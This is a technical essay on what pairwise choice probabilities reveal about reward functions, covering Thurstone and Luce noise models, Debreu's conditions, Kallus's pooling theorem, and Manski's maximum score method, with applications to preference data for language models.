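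The normal link is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent random variables is normal, both are normal. Independent noise that gives a normal link must therefore be normal.

The ambiguity in the noise matters for predicting choices among three or more responses, but not for learning rewards from pairs, where the reward gaps depend only on the link. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a rater picks the best of the three.

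| Noise | A chosen | B chosen | C chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 |
| Gumbel with its sign reversed | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.868 |

Both rows correspond to the same pairwise probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, yet the worst response wins about twice as often with Gumbel noise. Yellott proves that if Luce's formula holds for all choices among two or three options, the noise must be Gumbel, up to a shift and a change of scale. His theorem assumes that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed across options. Without independence, a shared noise term with any distribution could be added to every option without changing any choice.

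Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would always identify the shape of the noise in this way, whatever that shape was. A year later, Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, disproved his own conjecture with the two probability densities

sinc²(x)(1 + cos 10πx) and sinc²(x)(1 + sin 10πx),

where sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx). Both are rapid ripples under the same central hump, but the ripples are a quarter of a cycle out of step. No change of location or unit turns one density into the other, yet they give identical probabilities for every choice among two or three options. The proof works because some wave frequencies are completely absent from both densities, and the remaining phase differences cancel whenever three options are compared. The uniqueness result for Gumbel noise still holds, because the Gumbel distribution contains every frequency.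 Yellott's earlier paper also shows that noise distributions of different shapes cannot agree on choices from sets of every size, so large enough sets would distinguish these two.

### Unequal and correlated noise

Case V was the simplest of five cases that Thurstone considered. In his general law, each response has its own noise and r stands for its mean perceived reward. The choice probability is

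P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / s(A, B)),

with s(A, B)² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the noise in the two responses, and ρ is the correlation between them.

*Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in which the noise in B is 1.5 times as large as in A, and the noise in C is 1.5 times as large as in B. If σ_A is 1, the gap is 1 between A and B and 1.5 between B and C. Judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, with probability 0.71. The larger gap is no easier to detect because B and C are more ambiguous than A and B. Anyone applying Case V to these two probabilities would conclude that the gaps were equal.

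Correlation between the two noise terms can have just as large an effect. Thurstone noted that the correlation is positive when a judge in a generous mood sees more excellence in both specimens. It can be negative when a fine specimen makes the other look worse. If two responses differ in reward by 0.5 and each has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the better one wins 64 per cent of the time when the correlation is zero. At a correlation of 0.9, which might be realistic for two nearly identical answers, it wins 87 per cent of the time.

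Thurstone saw that a separate correlation for each pair would make the problem insoluble, because every new observed proportion would add an unknown. Ten responses provide 45 choice probabilities. For comparison, the table counts the unknowns that remain after fixing a zero point and a unit.

| Assumption about the noise | Unknowns for n responses | Unknowns for 10 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate standard deviations, and a separate correlation for each pair | 2n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2 | 63 |
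| Separate standard deviations, one common correlation (Case I) | 2n − 1 | 19 |
| Separate standard deviations, no correlation (Case III) | 2n − 2 | 18 |
| Equal standard deviations, no correlation (Case V) | n − 1 | 9 |

Thurstone concluded that Case I needs at least five specimens, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. But having enough equations doesn't always determine the unknowns. If all the standard deviations are equal, a common correlation only changes the unit, so no number of pairs can reveal it. If all the mean rewards are equal, every choice probability is 1/2 whatever the standard deviations and correlations are.

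Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that, in the general case with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means, variances and correlations give exactly the same pairwise probabilities, even after fixing the zero point and the unit. The table below gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. Their mean rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1.5 when the noise is equal, and 0, 0.8 and 1.5 when it is unequal.

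| Comparison | Equal noise: gap and s | Unequal noise: gap and s | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.5 and 1 | 0.8 and 1.6 | 0.69 |
| C over B | 1.0 and 1 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.84 |
| C over A | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.93 |

Dividing each gap by its s gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in both columns, so no number of pairwise labels could distinguish the two cases. But the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B with equal noise, and smaller with unequal noise. The better policy also changes. Giving A or C with equal probability averages 0.75 in both cases, which is better than always giving B if B's reward is 0.5 and worse if it is 0.8.

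Because s(A, B) is always positive, A wins more than half the time exactly when its mean reward is higher. Pairwise choices therefore still determine the order of the mean rewards under Thurstone's general law. If the noise varies between pairs and is not normal, this result needs a separate argument.

Ameli and colleagues use a version of the general law to rank chatbots from human votes. They calculate certain measures of dissimilarity between chatbots from the fitted covariances and treat these measures as unique. The example shows that win probabilities alone cannot determine the standard deviations of the differences, which are 1, 1 and 1 in one column and 1.6, 0.7 and 1 in the other. Such measures can therefore be unique only if the covariances are restricted further.

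Richer data can remove much of this ambiguity. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, reports Tsai's result that identifying Thurstone's unrestricted model takes n + 2 constraints. For more than two responses, this is fewer than the 2n constraints that separate pairwise probabilities require. Tsai's setting needs fewer because each judge compares several pairs, which shows how one person's answers vary together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, if the noise is normal, choices of the best of three responses identify all the means and covariances up to shift and scale.

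## What an unknown link shared by all pairs still reveals

If one unknown increasing link applies to all pairs of responses, choice probabilities contain some information about how much better one response is than another, because we can compare the probabilities for different pairs. They show only which response is better if each pair may have its own link, though people often say this is true even for a shared link.

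In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C, raters choose C over B more often than B over A. Taking square roots of the rewards would make the gap between B and C smaller than the gap between A and B. A shared link would then have to assign the higher probability to the smaller gap, which no increasing function does.

For any four responses W, X, Y and Z, a shared and strictly increasing link implies that

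P(W over X) > P(Y over Z) exactly when r(W) − r(X) > r(Y) − r(Z).

The choice probabilities therefore determine the order of the reward gaps between responses, as well as the order of the responses themselves. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so there are 45 gaps to order, and each comparison between two gaps rules out some reward functions that would otherwise fit.

### Why economists expected only an ordering

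The belief that choices reveal only how a person ranks the options has a long history in economics. It is one tenet of the doctrine that Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call ordinalism. On this view, choices could not reveal that a person prefers hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than she prefers tea to herbal tea. The economist R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that only introspection, or asking people about their experience, could support such a comparison.

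Allen was right about single choices. But suppose she picks hot chocolate over coffee nine times in ten, and tea over herbal tea six times in ten. If the same link connects both frequencies to her preferences, we can infer that the first utility gap is larger without asking her. Baccelli and Mongin describe this as one of three ways the philosopher Patrick Suppes tried to base utility differences on choices. They find it unclear whether Suppes thought such differences measure the strength of a preference. The mathematics doesn't settle that question, because it recovers the number r in the formula, which measures felt intensity only if felt intensity governs the error rate.

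The argument requires the link to depend on the difference between the rewards. *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) studies a weaker model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is some function G(r(A), r(B)) that rises with the first reward and falls with the second. The same G applies to every pair, but it need not depend on the difference. We can then apply any increasing transformation to the rewards, such as a square root, and redefine G to undo the transformation first. All the choice probabilities stay the same, so they identify only the ordering, and the common statement about increasing links is correct for this model.

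The ranking of gaps also fails for choices that never vary. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, quote an adage from psychophysics that equally often noticed differences are equal, "unless noticed always or never". A person will always take six cents over five, and a large sum over nothing. Treating the two probabilities of 1 as evidence of equal gaps would be, in their words, "intuitively absurd". They therefore assume that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

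### The quadruple condition

The economist Gerard Debreu worked out when a set of choice probabilities can come from a shared link, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates the result with two conditions. The first is the quadruple condition, which requires that for any four responses W, X, Y and Z,

P(W over X) ≥ P(Y over Z) if and only if P(W over Y) ≥ P(X over Z).

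Any model with a shared, strictly increasing link satisfies this condition. The left-hand side is equivalent to r(W) − r(X) ≥ r(Y) − r(Z). Adding r(X) − r(Y) to both sides gives r(W) − r(Y) ≥ r(X) − r(Z), which is equivalent to the right-hand side. Neither reward inequality involves the link, so the condition tests the assumption of a shared link without specifying one.

The following probabilities fail the test:

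| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| W over X | 0.70 |
| X over Y | 0.60 |
| Y over Z | 0.60 |
| W over Y | 0.75 |
| X over Z | 0.80 |
| W over Z | 0.85 |

Raters choose W over X more often than Y over Z, so the reward gap between W and X should be larger than the gap between Y and Z. Adding the gap between X and Y to both gives the gap between W and Y and the gap between X and Z, so the gap between W and Y should also be the larger of these two. But raters choose W over Y less often than X over Z, so no reward function fits these data under any shared link.

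These probabilities do satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that if one response beats a second and the second beats a third, each with probability at least one half, the first beats the third with a probability at least as high as either of those. The quadruple condition is therefore stricter. Ryan makes the same point with a link under which the better response wins with probability (1 + gap)/2, capped at 0.75. With rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, the first response beats the second 55 per cent of the time. The quadruple condition then requires the first to beat the third more often than the second does, but both beat it 75 per cent of the time. The condition fails because the link is flat once it reaches the cap, so different gaps give the same probability.

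Davidson and Marschak show that strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that some reward function fits when there are only three responses. Ryan notes, citing a 1964 paper by Scott, that even the quadruple condition is not always enough for larger sets. This is because a reward function has to satisfy all the comparisons between reward gaps at once, and a longer chain of comparisons can be contradictory even when every group of four responses satisfies the condition.

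Davidson and Marschak give a direct method for a finite set of n responses. Ranking the choice probabilities gives n(n − 1)/2 linear inequalities in the n unknown rewards. If the inequalities have a solution, some increasing curve passes through the resulting points, so a shared link exists. Linear programming can quickly check whether there is a solution. After fixing a zero and a unit, it can also find the smallest and largest value each reward could take.

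### Debreu's richness condition

The second condition concerns the variety of responses. For every response W and every π between 0 and 1, if W beats one response with probability at least π and another with probability at most π, then W must beat some response with probability exactly π.

No finite set of responses can meet this requirement unless all of them are equally good. Suppose W beats X with probability 0.7. By convention, W beats itself with probability 0.5, so for every number between 0.5 and 0.7 there must be a response that W beats with exactly that probability, which takes infinitely many responses. A language model has only finitely many responses of any given length, so the condition can hold at best approximately for these.

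Debreu proved that if both conditions hold, there is a reward function whose gaps are in the same order as the choice probabilities. Davidson and Marschak add that any two such functions differ only by a shift and a change of scale. Their version of Debreu's result also requires continuity, but Ryan's does not. Davidson and Marschak also offer an alternative set of conditions, one of which requires any two responses to have a *stochastic midpoint*, a third response that loses to the better of the two exactly as often as it beats the worse.

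Debreu's richness condition is sufficient but not necessary for a reward function to exist. In an example of Ryan's, the rewards fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the response with the higher reward wins with probability 3/4 + gap/4, where gap is the difference in rewards. No choice probability falls between 0.5 and 0.75, so the condition fails, yet a reward function exists because the example is defined using one. It is also unique up to shift and scale, because rewards that fill an interval are enough for uniqueness even when the link is discontinuous.

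Debreu's later paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (republished in 2013) derives the result from a theorem about three families of parallel lines in a plane. We can picture this by arranging the responses from worst to best along a horizontal and a vertical side of a square, and marking each point with the probability that the horizontal response beats the vertical one. Points with equal probabilities form curves. If all pairs share a link, stretching both sides in the same way can turn these curves into parallel diagonal lines. The diagonal, horizontal and vertical lines are the three families, and the positions of the responses along the stretched sides are their rewards. Any further uneven stretching would bend the diagonals again, so we can choose only the zero point and the unit of the rewards.

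### Why only the zero point and the unit are free

Suppose two models give the same choice probability for every pair. One has rewards r and link F, the other has rewards s and link G, and both links are strictly increasing.

1. For every pair of responses, F(r(A) − r(B)) = G(s(A) − s(B)). A larger gap in r means a higher probability, which means a larger gap in s. So there is an increasing function m for which s(A) − s(B) = m(r(A) − r(B)).
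2. Take three responses for which r(A) − r(B) = u and r(B) − r(C) = v. Then r(A) − r(C) = u + v. The corresponding gaps in s are m(u), m(v) and m(u + v). Gaps in s also add up, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).
3. Suppose the rewards r fill an interval of length L. Dividing it into n equal steps gives m(L/n) = m(L)/n. Adding k of these steps gives m(kL/n) = k·m(L)/n. So m is proportional to the gap at every rational fraction of L.
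4. Any other gap lies between rational fractions that can be as close together as we like. Because m is increasing, its value at that gap lies between its values at those fractions. So m(g) = ag for every gap g, where a = m(L)/L.

Every gap in s is therefore a times the gap in r, so s = ar + c for some constant c. The links must satisfy G(ag) = F(g), so G is F with its horizontal axis stretched by a factor of a. Once we choose a unit for the rewards, the choice probabilities also determine the link over the range of gaps that occur.

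The equation in step 2 is Cauchy's functional equation. It also has irregular, nonlinear solutions, but none of them is increasing. For example, s cannot square every positive gap, because gaps of 1 and 2 would become 1 and 4, while the gap of 3 that spans them would become 9 instead of the required 5.

With few responses, the equation applies to only a few gaps. For rewards of 0, 1 and 3, it requires only that m(3) = m(1) + m(2), so rewards of 0, 1 and 2.5 are also possible.

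### Pooling gaps from many prompts

Debreu's theorem assumes that any two responses can be compared. But raters of language models compare responses to the same prompt, and each prompt may have few plausible responses. Kallus adapts the argument by collecting gaps from many prompts that share one link.

Kallus's Theorem 3 concerns a set of candidate reward functions, each implied by a policy that training might produce. Let t be the reward gap that a candidate assigns to a pair of responses, t\* the true gap, and M the largest absolute value of t. The candidate fits the choice probabilities only if t\* = m(t) for some non-decreasing function m. The theorem assumes some regularity, such as bounded gaps, and the following condition on the data.

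There must be a number δ > 0 such that, for every candidate and all gaps u and v with |u| < M, |v| < δ and |u + v| < M, some prompt x has three responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ with

t(x; y₁, y₂) = u and t(x; y₂, y₃) = v,

and raters might compare any two of the three.

The true reward therefore equals a·h(x, y) + b(x), where h is the candidate's reward. The multiplier a ≥ 0 is the same for all prompts, while b(x) is the usual free constant for each prompt.

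The proof follows the steps above, except that the condition covers adding a gap v to another gap u only when v is small. A large v can be split into N equal parts, each smaller than δ, and adding these to u one at a time gives m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) for large gaps too.

Different prompts can supply different values of u and v. One prompt might have responses separated by gaps of 0.40 and 0.01, and another by gaps of 0.41 and 0.01. Kallus assumes that the number of possible responses is finite, so the required variety must come from the prompts. This makes the theorem far more applicable to language models than a condition on one prompt's responses would be, but the theorem requires the link to be the same for all prompts. If raters find proofs harder to judge than poems, gaps from the two kinds of prompt are not on the same scale.

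At least three responses per prompt are necessary. If every prompt came with one fixed pair, no gap would be the sum of two others. The function m would only have to be increasing and satisfy m(−u) = −m(u), so the data would reveal only the ranking of the gaps, however many prompts there were. Many preference datasets contain a single labelled pair for each prompt, but Kallus's condition can still hold for them because it concerns the pairs that raters could have compared. If the two responses are independent draws from the reference policy, any two responses it can produce could have formed the pair.

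The theorem describes what unlimited data would reveal, and Kallus uses it to justify methods that learn a policy without choosing a link.

### A case with three responses, then more

The earlier example with three responses shows how much a small set leaves undetermined. Raters choose response 1 over 2 with probability 0.7, 2 over 3 with probability 0.8, and 1 over 3 with probability 0.903. Setting r(3) = 0 and r(1) = 1 fixes the zero and the unit, so r(2) is the only unknown reward.

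Response 2 loses to 1 and beats 3, so r(2) lies between r(3) = 0 and r(1) = 1. We can learn no more than that from the ordering alone. But 2 beats 3 with probability 0.8, and 1 beats 2 with probability 0.7, so r(2) − 0 must be greater than 1 − r(2). This puts r(2) above 0.5. Any value between 0.5 and 1 keeps the three gaps in the right order, so some increasing link produces the observed probabilities from it.

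The ordering of the gaps is enough to settle some questions about policies. Suppose one policy always gives response 2, and another gives response 1 with probability p and response 3 otherwise. The second policy's average reward is p, so it is better when p is greater than r(2). An ordering of the responses alone cannot determine which policy is better for any p strictly between 0 and 1, but the ordering of the gaps shows that the second is worse whenever p is 0.5 or less.

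A fourth response can halve the range of possible values for r(2). If it loses to 1 exactly as often as it beats 3, it is a stochastic midpoint, so r(4) = 0.5. In this example, raters prefer 2 to 4 with probability 0.567. This is less than the 0.7 probability that they prefer 1 to 2, so the gap between 2 and 4 is smaller than the gap between 1 and 2. Therefore r(2) − 0.5 < 1 − r(2), so r(2) is less than 0.75.

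The analyst can continue this process with more midpoints. Suppose the raters follow the logistic link, but the analyst doesn't know this. The table shows what the analyst can infer from the order of the gaps after each new response.

| Response added | Midpoint of | Its reward | Remaining range for r(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
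| 6 | 4 and 5 | 0.625 | 0.563 to 0.625 |
| 7 | 4 and 6 | 0.563 | 0.594 to 0.625 |
| 8 | 6 and 7 | 0.594 | 0.609 to 0.625 |
| 9 | 6 and 8 | 0.609 | 0.617 to 0.625 |

Each midpoint halves the range of possible values for r(2), so a set with enough midpoints determines r(2) as precisely as we like, and we don't have to assume a shape for the link.

This would be harder in practice, because the example uses exact probabilities and an analyst would have to estimate them from labels. In the row for response 5, the upper limit falls to 0.625 because raters prefer 5 to 2 slightly more often than they prefer 2 to 4, with probabilities 0.572 and 0.567. It would take more than 80,000 labels on each of the two pairs to make that difference twice its standard error. The analyst would also have to find responses that are midpoints, and could confirm each one only to within sampling error.

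If no two reward gaps in a finite set of responses are equal, the rewards are never fully determined up to shift and scale, because a small enough change to one reward doesn't change the order of the gaps. Equal gaps, which Davidson and Marschak discuss, can remove this ambiguity. For example, if each of five responses beats the next with probability 0.6, the four gaps between neighbours are equal, so the rewards must be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, up to shift and scale, which is as much as an infinite set could reveal.

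### How an unknown link can change the best policy

The range left by a small set can contain the value that decides between two policies. Wang and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 2, using the same three probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903 and only two candidate links. One is the logistic link. The other is made of straight lines:

F(g) = 0.5 + g for gaps from 0 to 0.3, and F(g) = 0.8 + 0.516(g − 0.3) for gaps from 0.3 to 0.5,

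with F(−g) = 1 − F(g) for negative gaps. (The formula in the paper is not symmetric around zero, but the example needs only this small correction.) The second link gives 0.7 at a gap of 0.2, 0.8 at a gap of 0.3 and 0.903 at a gap of 0.5.

| Link | r(1) | r(2) | r(3) | r(2) after setting r(1) = 1 and r(3) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | 0.621 |
| Straight lines | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

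An agent can choose either outcome 2 for certain or a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 with probability 0.39. On the rescaled rewards, the gamble is worth 0.61. It is worse than outcome 2 under the logistic link, where outcome 2 is worth 0.621, but better under the other link, where outcome 2 is worth 0.6. Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, with 0.39 on outcome 1, which makes the gamble worse under both links. Swapping them gives the reversal needed to prove the lemma.

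The lemma is consistent with Debreu's theorem because the two concern different sets of outcomes. The lemma's environment has only three final outcomes, and Wang and colleagues let raters compare only trajectories that the agent can produce, so there is no fourth outcome to serve as a midpoint. In the table of midpoints, the range for r(2) includes 0.61 until the ninth response raises the lower limit to 0.617, which shows that the gamble is worse.

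In this example, a wrong choice between the gamble and outcome 2 would lose only about 0.01 under either link, or 1 per cent of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The potential loss is greater if the link could be any increasing function. A gamble with a 0.75 chance of outcome 1 could then be better or worse than outcome 2 by up to 0.25.

A mild assumption about the link's shape narrows the range considerably. The logistic and normal links both rise more and more slowly as a positive gap grows. Any link does so if the difference between the two noise terms is most likely to be near zero and becomes steadily less likely further out. Between the known points, the average slope must then never increase:

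0.2 / (1 − r(2)) ≥ 0.1 / (2r(2) − 1) ≥ 0.103 / (1 − r(2)).

The first inequality requires r(2) to be at least 0.6, and the second requires it to be at most 0.663. Together they narrow the range from a width of 0.5 to 0.063 without any new data. The range still includes 0.61 because both links in the lemma have this shape. The link made of straight lines gives exactly the lower limit because its slope stays constant up to a gap of 0.3.

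If we add response 4, and 1 beats 4 and 4 beats 3 with probability 0.753 each, as they do under the logistic link, the same calculation with five gaps instead of three puts r(2) between 0.611 and 0.625. Outcome 2 is then better than the gamble under every link of this shape.

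## When the noise may differ from pair to pair

A shared link is doubtful if raters find proofs harder to judge than poems, or find two nearly identical answers easier to compare than two that take different approaches. We can allow for this by giving each pair its own link:

P(A chosen over B) = F_AB(r(A) − r(B)).

Each F_AB is strictly increasing and equals 1/2 at zero, but the link for one pair places no restriction on the link for another.

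### Why only the ordering is left

Suppose the rewards r fit the choice probabilities, which all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Let r′ = h(r), where h is any strictly increasing function, such as a square root. Then r′ fits equally well if we can find a suitable link for every pair.

1. If r(A) is greater than r(B), raters choose A with some probability P above 1/2. Because h is increasing, the new gap r′(A) − r′(B) is also positive.
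2. The new link for this pair has to equal 1/2 at zero and P at the new gap. No other pair uses this link, so any increasing curve through those two points will do.
3. One such curve is the logistic link with its own scale, σ(kg), where k = ln(P/(1 − P)) / (r′(A) − r′(B)). Both parts of the fraction are positive, so k is positive and the curve rises.
4. If r(A) equals r(B), then P is 1/2 and the new gap is zero, so every allowed link fits.

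A reward function that ranks any pair of responses differently from the true reward cannot fit the choice probabilities, because under every allowed link the response with the higher reward is chosen more than half the time. The identified set therefore contains exactly the reward functions that rank the responses in the true order.

The rewards 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C show how this works when h is the square root.

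| Comparison | Choice probability | Original gap | Gap after taking square roots | Link that fits the new gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | σ(g) |
| C over B | 0.88 | 2 | 0.73 | σ(2.73g) |
| C over A | 0.95 | 3 | 1.73 | σ(1.73g) |

On the new scale, C is only slightly better than B, but raters judge that pair with very little noise. Choice probabilities alone can't show whether the gap is large or the comparison is easy, though other measurements, such as response times, might.

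This model is flexible enough to fit even the six probabilities that failed the quadruple condition, because the majorities put W, X, Y and Z in a consistent order. For a finite set of responses, only a cycle of majorities would contradict the model, such as one in which most raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

An analyst who thinks difficulty varies mainly between prompts could use a separate link for each prompt. The results for a shared link would then hold within each prompt but not across prompts.

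### Mean-zero and median-zero noise

The proof requires every link to be 1/2 at zero, which is an assumption about the noise. Let u be the noise in A minus the noise in B, so that raters choose A when r(A) − r(B) + u is positive. If the rewards are equal, raters choose A when u is positive, so the link is 1/2 at zero when u has median zero, meaning it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

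Even if u has a mean of zero, so that raters perceive the reward gap correctly on average, they may choose the worse response more often than the better one. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and u is −2 with probability 0.6 and +3 with probability 0.4. The mean of u is −1.2 + 1.2 = 0. Raters perceive a gap of −1 with probability 0.6 and a gap of 4 with probability 0.4, so they choose A only 40 per cent of the time. Noise like this could arise if A's merit lies in one subtle step of an argument, which raters usually overlook but find impressive when they notice it.

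The same construction works for any gap and any choice probability. If B is better than A by 1, raters still choose A 90 per cent of the time when u is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, and the mean of u is again zero. In general, we can put the required probability on each side of the point where the choice changes, then adjust the two values until the mean of u is zero. Every reward function therefore fits every set of choice probabilities, so we can't even tell from the data which response is better.

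Under Thurstone's general law, choices still reveal the order of mean rewards because normal noise is symmetric, so its mean and median coincide. Choices would also reveal this order if u had any other symmetric distribution, even one that differed from pair to pair.

The condition concerns the difference between the two noise terms, so it is not enough for each term to have a median of zero. Suppose two responses have equal rewards. The noise in A is −1, 0 or 4, and the noise in B is −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in each case. Both medians are zero, but if the two terms are independent, A seems better 64 per cent of the time and worse 32 per cent. The difference between independent noise terms does have a median of zero if they have the same distribution, or if each is symmetric around zero.

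Part of the ordering can sometimes be recovered even when the median of the noise is not zero. Tang (2009), in *Binary Regressions with Bounded Median Dependence*, studies noise whose median is known only to lie within certain limits. If raters' liking for long answers could shift the median of u by up to 0.2 in either direction, a majority for A would show only that A is at most 0.2 worse than B. Majorities would then be certain to favor the better answer only when the two rewards differ by more than 0.2.

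### Rewards as weighted features

Econometricians have studied these assumptions for decades in models of binary choices, such as a commuter's choice between car and bus. In the standard model, a person picks the first option when x·β + u is positive, where x lists the observed variables, called regressors, and β their unknown weights.

To apply this to a pair of responses A and B, let x be A's features minus B's. If graders have scored every response for accuracy and clarity, x = (2, −1) means that A is two points more accurate than B and one point less clear. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, with weights β, and x·β is the reward gap. If the distribution of the noise changes with x, the link differs from pair to pair.

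In 1988 the economist Charles Manski worked out what can be identified in this model under each of several assumptions about u. The table gives his results in terms of links.

| Assumption about the noise | What it means for the links | What the choice probabilities identify |
|---|---|---|
| Mean zero for every x | They can take any value at zero | Nothing about β |
| Median zero for every x | They may differ between pairs, but equal 1/2 at zero | β up to scale, if features vary richly enough |
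| Depends on x only through x·β | One curve for all pairs, which might fall as well as rise | β up to scale and sign, if features vary richly enough |
| Independent of x, distribution unknown | One increasing link for all pairs | β up to scale, if features vary richly enough |
| Independent of x, distribution known | One known link | β exactly, if no feature is a weighted sum of the others |

In the second row, the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, which excludes most increasing transformations. The result therefore does not contradict the proof that only the ordering of rewards can be identified when the link function may differ from pair to pair.

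Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.62. Consider pairs in which A is one point less clear than B but more accurate by a points. The reward gap is a − 0.62, so most raters choose B when a is below 0.62 and A when it is above. If a can take any value, the point where the majority changes gives the weight of clarity relative to accuracy, however noisy the choices are on either side. Doubling both weights would not move that point, so the data do not determine the scale of the weights.

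Manski proved this result in 1985 under conditions that Komarova builds on in *Binary choice models with discrete regressors* (2013) and states in its 2009 working version. The differences in features must not all lie in a smaller subspace, as they would if clarity always rose in step with accuracy. At least one feature with a nonzero weight must also be able to take values all along the real line, whatever the values of the other features.

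The data must also include pairs whose options have nearly equal rewards. A review of Manski's 1985 paper, *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response*, notes that the weights β may not be identified even up to scale if the features are bounded. If the rewards in every pair differ by at least some minimum margin, for instance, a small enough change in the weights reverses none of the predicted majorities.

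### What full independence adds

When the features vary richly, β is known up to scale whether or not we assume that u is independent of them. Assuming independence also lets us predict how often raters will choose each response in a new pair, provided the pair's gap lies in the range already observed. We can do this because all pairs then share one link, whose shape we can learn from the data once we choose a unit for β.

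If the noise is assumed only to have a zero median, the weights β predict only which option in a pair is more likely to be chosen. Rosen and Ura (2024), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, point out that β does not determine the choice probability of even a single comparison in this model. In *The ET Interview* (Tamer, 2019), Manski said that knowing which option has a probability above one half is still a real prediction, and he described it as partial identification of the choice probabilities.

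Independence matters more when the features take only a few values, as they do when graders score accuracy and clarity from 1 to 5. Differences are then whole numbers from −4 to 4, so the majority preference can't switch at exactly 0.62. Raters prefer a response that is two points clearer and one point less accurate, so the weight of clarity is above 1/2. They also prefer a response that is two points more accurate and three points less clear, so the weight is below 2/3. No other pair narrows this range.

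If the noise is independent of the features, the analyst can also compare choice probabilities between pairs. Let accuracy have weight 1 and clarity have weight w. In one pair, the first response is two points more accurate and three points less clear than the second. In another pair, the first response is one point less accurate and two points clearer. Raters choose the first response less often in the first pair than in the other, so 2 − 3w < −1 + 2w, which means w is above 0.6. A similar comparison shows that w is below 0.625.

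| Scoring scale | Assumption about the noise | Possible weights for clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Median zero | 0.5 to 0.667 |
| 1 to 10 | Median zero | 0.6 to 0.625 |
| 1 to 5 | Independent of the features | 0.6 to 0.625 |

In this example, full independence narrows the interval of possible weights as much as doubling the number of points on the scale, but doesn't reduce it to a single value. *On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models* (2023) notes that point identification fails with discrete features even under independence. The exceptions occur when raters are exactly divided. If the true weight were 0.5, they would split evenly between two responses when one is one point more accurate but two points less clear than the other, and the tie would reveal the weight.

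### Finding the bounds

With more features, each observed majority gives a linear inequality in the weights. Komarova shows that the weights satisfying all of these inequalities form a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides. To find the range of one weight, her procedure eliminates the others one at a time. Each inequality containing the weight being eliminated bounds it above or below in terms of the remaining weights. Requiring every lower bound to be below every upper bound gives new inequalities without that weight. The final bounds on the last weight are as narrow as the assumptions allow.

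These bounds depend only on which response the majority prefers in each pair. Komarova proves that estimated sets converge to the true set arbitrarily fast, because there are finitely many pairs and the estimated set is exactly right once the majority in every pair is correctly identified. Identifying them all could still take a lot of data. On the ten-point scale, the upper limit of 0.625 comes from a pair in which one response is five points more accurate than the other but eight points less clear, and its reward is only 0.04 higher. Under a logistic link, that response would win 51 per cent of the time, and distinguishing this from an even split by two standard errors would take about 10,000 labels.

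In practice, the inequalities may have no solution. This happened when Komarova analysed data on whether married women worked, using their education, age, experience and number of children. The cause may be sampling error, which can reverse a few majorities, or a wrong model, for example one that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of the features when it is not.

Komarova also simulated choices with discrete features and noise that had a median of zero but depended on the features. Logit and probit, which assume a single logistic or normal link, gave weights inside the identified set but far from the true ones. A single estimate can therefore look precise when a wide range of weights is consistent with the data.

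### Maximum score

Manski's maximum score method estimates β without requiring a choice of link. For each candidate weight vector b, it predicts that raters choose A whenever x·b is positive, and counts the labels it predicts correctly. The estimate is the b with the highest count.

Manski told Tamer that he developed this method as a graduate student, while trying to understand why maximum likelihood works and whether other sensible criteria would work too. His 1975 version assumed that the noise terms for a person's options were independent and identically distributed. For two options, this implies that the difference between the noise terms has a median of zero, and the 1985 version required only that.

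The method works because the true weights predict the majority choice for every pair. If 80 per cent of raters choose A over B, predicting A matches 80 per cent of the labels for that pair. No other rule can match more labels on any pair, so none can match more in total. This argument holds even if the noise differs from pair to pair, provided its median is zero for each pair.

Fitting a single logistic link does not provide this protection. Suppose the true reward gives accuracy a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.62. Response X is one point more accurate than Z, and Y is one point clearer than Z, so the rewards are 1 for X, 0.62 for Y and 0 for Z. Raters find accuracy hard to check and clarity easy to see. They choose X over Z with probability 0.60, Y over Z with probability 0.80, and X over Y with probability 0.55. In each pair, most raters choose the response with the higher true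 reward.

| Method | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Reward of Z | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, equal labels on each pair | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0 | 61.7% |
| Maximum score | Highest | Middle | Lowest | 65.0% |

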